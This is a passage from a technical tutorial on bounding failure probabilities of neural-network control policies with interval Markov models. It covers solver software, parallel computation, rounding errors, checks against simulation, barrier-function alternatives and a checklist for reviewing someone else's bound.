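Groups also work when the policy chooses actions at random and the environment is deterministic. Each action then takes the place of a noise piece, except that its probability is an interval. Suppose the network brakes with a probability in [0.7, 0.9] and otherwise accelerates, and the largest failure bound is 0.1 in the braking group and 0.4 in the accelerating group. Applying the ordering method to the actions instead of the cells gives an upper bound of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19.

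The choice of model depends mostly on what the analyst knows about the noise. For additive Gaussian noise in two or three dimensions, ordinary intervals from the exact formula already converge, so groups are less necessary. The set-valued model suits nonlinear dynamics and noise of almost any known distribution, if the analyst can enclose the reachable sets and a moderate number of noise pieces is enough. With independent noise and five or more state variables, the product-form model may be the only one that fits in memory. If the analyst has only sampled runs, the exact group probabilities Pⱼ are unavailable, and Gracia and Lahijanian suggest that multi-interval models may then have the advantage.

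## Running the computation and checking the result

Software already exists for ordinary and product-form interval models, but an analyst may have to write the solver for set-valued and multi-interval models. Most available programs only solve a finished model, so building the abstraction is a separate step.

### The software

The model checker PRISM has supported interval Markov chains and interval MDPs since version 4.8, released in July 2023. The current version of PRISM (2026) is 4.11. Its queries name the choice first and the adversary second, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains. For a horizon of 7 steps, the upper and lower bounds are

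```
Pmaxmax=? [ F<=7 "unsafe" ]
Pminmin=? [ F<=7 "all_unsafe" ]
```

The second label marks only the cells that are entirely unsafe.

A second model checker, Storm, gained these features in stages. Version 1.9.0 (2024) introduced interval models and robust value iteration, and version 1.12.0 (2026) added the verification of interval Markov chains. Version 1.13.0 (May 2026) was the first to support step-bounded properties for interval models, so older versions are unsuitable for the problem treated here. The current release is 1.14.0. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial in Python that includes interval MDPs.

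*IntervalMDP.jl*, the Julia package by Mathiesen and colleagues, also solves product-form models. It calls the higher of the adversary's two values "optimistic", because its examples concern reaching a goal. When the target is the unsafe set, the optimistic value is the worst case. The two-cell model solved by hand earlier makes a good first test:

```
using IntervalMDP
sets = IntervalAmbiguitySets(;
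    lower = [0.5 0.3 0.0
             0.1 0.2 0.0
             0.0 0.1 1.0],
    upper = [0.8 0.6 0.0
             0.4 0.5 0.0
             0.1 0.3 1.0])
chain = IntervalMarkovChain(sets, [1])
crash = FiniteTimeReachability([3], 3)
spec = Specification(crash, Optimistic, Maximize)
V, steps, change = solve(VerificationProblem(chain, spec))
```

Each column holds the transitions out of one state, and state 3 is the unsafe cell. The values in V should be 0.415, 0.561 and 1. With `Pessimistic` and `Minimize`, they should be 0.042, 0.151 and 1. Some function names have changed since the 2024 paper, so its examples may need editing.

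| Program | Builds the abstraction | Input |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | no | model description or list of transitions |
| Storm | no | model files or Python |
| *IntervalMDP.jl* | no, but a companion package does | Julia matrices, or files from PRISM and bmdp-tool |
| bmdp-tool | no | text file with one transition per line |
| IMPaCT | yes | dynamics, noise and grid, in C++ |

The bmdp-tool file format covers only reachability and doesn't record whether there is a step limit, so the analyst has to supply the limit separately.

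The companion package, IntervalMDPAbstractions.jl, builds models for linear, nonlinear and several other kinds of systems. Its documentation warns against reusing the lower-bound labels for the upper bound when regions don't line up with the grid, and the package has a function that converts the specification.

*IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) presents a C++ program that builds and solves interval models. The program handles safety, reachability and reach-avoid properties over finite and infinite horizons, and its examples have between 2 and 14 state variables. The number of variables alone does not show how fine the grid is. In 14 dimensions, cutting each axis into two parts gives 16,384 cells and cutting it into three gives 4.8 million, so any grid that fits in memory is very coarse. The developers warn in the program's repository that recent additions may contain bugs, and point users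 to version 1.0, which passed a conference's repeatability evaluation.

For a trained policy, the analyst also needs a network verifier to bound the actions over each cell, and usually has to write the code that passes those bounds to the abstraction.

### Solving on many processors

Mathiesen and colleagues update different cells at the same time and parallelise both parts of the ordering method, the sorting and the filling.

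For the sorting they use *bitonic sort*, which compares many pairs at once. With 1,024 successors it needs 55 rounds of simultaneous comparisons.

Each successor gets what the earlier ones have left over, and that amount depends only on a running total, so the filling does not have to be done one successor at a time. At s₁ in the second sweep of the two-cell example, the order is the unsafe cell, s₂, s₁, and a probability of 0.4 remains after each successor has received the lower end of its interval.

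| Successor | Room in its interval | Room in the intervals before it | Still available | Extra probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s₁ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Once the running totals in the third column are known, separate processors can fill in the rows in parallel. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, gives all the totals in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of successors.

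IMPaCT originally solved the inner problem with a general linear programming library. According to IMPaCT's *IMDP (class IMDP)*, newer versions of its functions solve it by sorting instead, so they don't need that library and can run on a graphics processor (GPU).

In 2024, Mathiesen and colleagues timed three programs on 35 models with a horizon of 200 steps, using a four-core desktop PC and a mid-range graphics card. The largest model had 42,634 states and 48 million transitions.

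| Program | Time for the largest model | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 seconds | 5.4 GB |
| PRISM | 1,235 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| *IntervalMDP.jl*, processor | 372 seconds | 4.9 GB |
| *IntervalMDP.jl*, GPU | 30 seconds | |

The times exclude loading the files. The GPU was faster only above roughly 25,000 transitions, because starting it takes time. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates Storm's support for interval models and the other programs have changed too. A more recent test, in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), covers only ordinary MDPs. Its GPU program was faster than PRISM and Storm except on small models.

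The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of running times. The processor version handled about 26 million transitions per second and the GPU version 320 million. A full table for 10,000 cells has 100 million transitions, so 7 steps would take about 27 seconds on the processor. At short horizons, building the model therefore usually takes longer than running the computation. An hour of operation at 100 decisions per second requires 360,000 sweeps, which would take the GPU 15 hours on the largest benchmark model.

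File format matters at this size, since Mathiesen and colleagues' binary format takes half the space of the text formats. *UMB* (2026) describes a binary format that PRISM and Storm now share.

### Rounding in the sweeps

A fixed horizon removes the convergence problem, but computers still round every sum and product. Let u be the largest relative error of a single operation, about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For a cell with m successors, one update adds up the lower ends, subtracts the extra probabilities one by one, and adds up the products. Each of these three calculations can be off by about m · u, so the error after k sweeps is at most about 3 · k · m · u.

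| 10,000 successors | 7 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 0.00000000002 | 0.0000000007 |
| Single precision | 0.013 | 0.36 |

Actual rounding errors are usually far smaller, because they partly cancel and because adding in pairs makes the error grow roughly with the logarithm of m rather than with m. Even so, single precision gives no useful guarantee here without a closer analysis. *IntervalMDP.jl* uses double precision by default when it moves a model to the GPU. This is enough for most purposes, but a computed bound as small as 10⁻¹² would be unreliable.

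Writing the intervals to a file can introduce a larger error. Suppose that 2,000 unsafe cells each have an upper probability of 0.0000004. Rounding to six decimals turns each of these probabilities into 0, which removes up to 0.0008 of failure probability from each step. The program must round lower ends down and upper ends up, at whatever precision the file uses.

*Directed rounding* keeps rounding errors in the sweeps from invalidating the bounds. Processors can round every result up or every result down, and for the upper bound the products and sums should round up. The probability left to distribute, 1 minus the sum of the lower ends, must also round up, so the sum of the lower ends must round down. For the lower bound these directions reverse, but the room in each interval, its upper end minus its lower end, must round up in both runs. If it rounded down in the lower-bound run, the safest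 successors would get slightly too little probability and more dangerous ones would get the rest.

*Rational arithmetic* avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction. *IntervalMDP.jl* supports this on the CPU but not the GPU, and Storm's Python package has supported exact intervals since version 1.13.0. However, the fractions grow with each step. If the intervals come from double-precision numbers, each step adds roughly 50 binary digits or more, so after 200 steps a single value may have over 10,000 digits. Exact sweeps also don't correct errors already in the intervals. For example, the Gaussian formula produces irrational numbers that must still be rounded outwards.

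Neither remedy protects against programming mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues give two examples from software for unlimited horizons. The published pseudocode of one supposedly sound algorithm had an omission that showed up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models, and one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards never finished on some inputs. Kohlen and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify interval iteration from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code with directed rounding. The verified code performs about as well as leading tools, but it handles ordinary MDPs with no step limit, not interval models.

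### Errors in the network bounds

The network bounds need closer checking than the sweeps. A mixed-integer solver typically stops and reports an optimum once the best value found is within 0.01 per cent of its proven limit, which is a gap of 0.002 for a logit of 20. The analyst should therefore use the proven limit even when the solver reports an optimum. That limit is also computed in floating point, and it can be off by much more than 0.002 if the solver wrongly discards part of the search. Linear relaxation with outward rounding avoids this error because it does no search.

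A bound that is sound for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, whose output depends on the number format and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove this in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

If a policy chooses actions at random, allowing for rounding error raises the upper bound only slightly. For example, if there are two actions and rounding changes each logit by at most 0.0001, each action's probability changes by at most 0.00005. Widening the probability intervals by that amount raises a 7-step upper bound by at most 0.00035. If the policy is deterministic, rounding can change which action it chooses. When its two logits differ by less than 0.0002 in some state, the verified network may brake there while the deployed one accelerates, so the model must allow both actions in that state.

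Only an error analysis of the network can guarantee that the margin is large enough. Comparing single- and double-precision outputs at many states gives only a rough idea of the size needed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a recent example of work on certifying networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic. Compressing the weights to 8 bits for an embedded chip usually changes the network far too much for a rounding margin to cover, so the compressed network needs its own verification.

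### Comparing the bound with simulation

Simulation can reveal a wrong bound. Suppose that the upper bound for one start state is 0.031 and that 50 of 1,000 simulated runs from that state fail. If the true probability were at most 0.031, the chance of 50 or more failures would be below 0.001, so something is wrong with the model, the code or the simulator. A failure rate well below the lower bound would also indicate an error.

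Agreement between the simulation and the computed bound proves much less than disagreement does. If n runs contain no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. For 300 runs, it is 0.01. This limit holds only for the distribution of start states used in the simulation. If one start in a hundred always leads to a crash, 300 runs from random starts still have a 5 per cent chance of showing no crash.

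It is better to start the runs in the cell with the highest upper bound, at several points including the corners. If the analyst picks the starting point with the highest failure rate, they need to measure that rate again with fresh runs, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Testing single steps is often more revealing. The analyst simulates one step from a chosen state 100,000 times and checks whether the share of runs that land in each target cell is compatible with its interval. This test can expose an interval that excludes the true probability, an error that can go unnoticed in the final result because the bounds over many steps are usually loose.

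Some checks need no simulation:

- The upper bound for a cell must never fall as the horizon grows, and must never be below the lower bound.
- Two solvers should give the same result for the same model file.
- An obviously dangerous policy, such as one that always accelerates, should get an upper bound near 1.

### When simulation shows 0.01 and the bound is 0.4

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs from random starts fail, and the upper bound on the failure probability from the worst start is 0.4. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the average failure probability is about [0.008, 0.012]. The two results are consistent, but the 40-fold gap between the bound and the observed failure rate needs an explanation.

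A high bound may be right even when the average failure probability is low. If 2 per cent of the starts fail with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.002, the average is 0.00996. Runs from the worst cell show whether the bound is right. If about 40 per cent of the runs from some state there fail, the policy is dangerous and no refinement will bring the bound much below 0.4.

If the failure rate is near 0.01 there too, the cause may lie in the abstraction, the simulator or the code:

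| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Cells are too large, or mix safe and unsafe states | Split the cells that contribute most to the gap |
| Harmless exits from the grid count as failures | Give the outside state the value 0 and solve again |
| Intervals come from too few samples | Solve once with the observed frequencies as exact probabilities |
| A few large cells absorb many successor regions | Turn merging off |
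| The adversary varies a constant, such as friction | Split the constant's range and solve each part |
| The simulator always takes the most probable action | Make it draw actions at random, as the verified policy does |
| The simulator looks for failures only at the end of a run | Check every step |
| The code that builds the intervals contains an error | Recompute one cell by hand |

Some of these tests, such as ignoring exits or treating frequencies as exact, help locate the problem but don't produce sound bounds. For example, if ignoring exits lowers the result from 0.4 to 0.02, the analyst should extend the grid and compute a sound bound on it.

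The analyst can also use the adversary's choices to decide which cell to split. The analyst takes the most probable path to failure under the adversary's worst-case distributions and looks for a real run through the same cells in the same order. If the dynamics rule out such a run, the path is an artifact of the abstraction, and the analyst splits the cell where it departs from the real behaviour.

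The lower bound can also reveal an error. If it is 0.05 for the worst cell but thousands of runs from that cell fail at a rate of 0.01, there must be an error somewhere, because looseness can only make a lower bound too low. A lower bound of 0.0001 is less useful as a check because it is compatible with almost any observed failure rate.

### Barrier functions as an alternative

A *barrier function* bounds the failure probability without dividing the state space into cells. It is a function B of the state that is never negative and satisfies two conditions for some constant c ≥ 0:

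- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
- E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x, where E is the average over the next state x′.

Then p(x, k) ≤ B(x) + k · c. The proof is the same kind of induction as for the interval model. For a safe state with k steps left,

p(x, k) = E[p(x′, k − 1)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + (k − 1) · c ≤ B(x) + k · c.

For the drone in the corridor, B(x) = x² works. The next position has mean 0.9x and variance 0.04, so E[B(x′)] = 0.81x² + 0.04, and c can be 0.04. The worst start in [0.4, 0.6] is 0.6, which gives a two-step bound of 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. The function B(x) = exp(5(x − 1)), with c ≈ 0.039, gives a tighter bound of exp(−2) + 2(0.039) ≈ 0.21.

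| Two steps from the cell [0.4, 0.6] | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| B(x) = x² | 0.44 |
| B(x) = exp(5(x − 1)) | 0.21 |
| Interval model, cells of width 0.2 | 0.064 |
| True worst case | 0.034 |

The barrier bounds also rise by c at every step. The bound from x² reaches 1 after 16 steps, and the exponential bound reaches 1 after 23. A function that depends on the number of steps left can give a tighter bound. The upper bounds U(c, k) of an interval model form such a function, which is constant within each cell and requires no additional constant.

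If the constant c is 0, the average of B never rises while the system is safe. B is then a *supermartingale* up to the first failure, and the bound holds for an unlimited number of steps. For the drone, no such function can give a bound below 1, because Gaussian gusts eventually push the drone past the edge.

The hard part is finding B. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how to train a neural network to serve as B. A training program fits the network to samples of the system's behaviour, and a solver for logical formulas then looks for a state that violates a condition. Any such state is added to the training data, and the loop repeats. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the network is a valid certificate, however it was trained. Abate argues that certificates can mitigate the explosion in the number of states, since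 they need no finite abstraction. However, the solver needs full knowledge of the dynamics and has to check the conditions over the whole continuous region, which gets harder with more dimensions and larger networks. Failure to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) remove the need to know the dynamics. They fit a strict barrier and a lenient one to simulated runs of the policy, each tolerating some level of violation at a chosen confidence. A network that compresses states into a few numbers then generates new states in the gap between the barriers, and further training on those states is meant to narrow it. The guarantee is weaker than a sound bound for every initial state. It assumes that the sampled runs are representative of those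 after deployment and that all initial states are safe. The second assumption is close to what verifying the initial states is supposed to establish.

| | Interval model | Barrier checked by a solver | Barrier fitted to runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | upper and lower bound for every start | upper bound for every start | violation levels at a stated confidence |
| Tightness | improves with smaller cells if the intervals are good enough | depends on the function found | depends on the function and the number of runs |
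| Dimension | number of cells grows exponentially | no grid, but the check gets harder | no grid and no check of every state |
| Horizon | one sweep per step | adds c per step, unlimited if c is 0 | length of the sampled runs |

The interval model is usually the better choice for a short horizon and a few state variables, because it gives both bounds and shows where they are loose. A barrier is worth trying when the grid no longer fits in memory or the horizon is very long.

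### A checklist for someone else's bound

1. Does the bound hold for every start state in a stated range, or only on average?
2. Is the verified policy the deployed one, with the same weights, number format and way of picking actions?
3. Did the upper bound maximise over both the position in the cell and the distribution, with a new choice at every step?
4. Did every cell with any unsafe state count as unsafe for the upper bound, and what happened to runs that left the grid?
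5. If the intervals come from data, does the stated confidence cover all of them at once, and were the samples independent?
6. Do the network bounds use the solver's proven limits, and does a softmax interval recomputed by hand agree?
7. Were the intervals rounded outwards, and did the sweeps use at least double precision?
8. Is there a lower bound too? Without one, a high upper bound may reflect either a dangerous policy or a coarse model.
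9. Did anyone simulate from the worst cell, and how many runs did they use?
10. Are the model file and the code available, so that a second solver can repeat the calculation?
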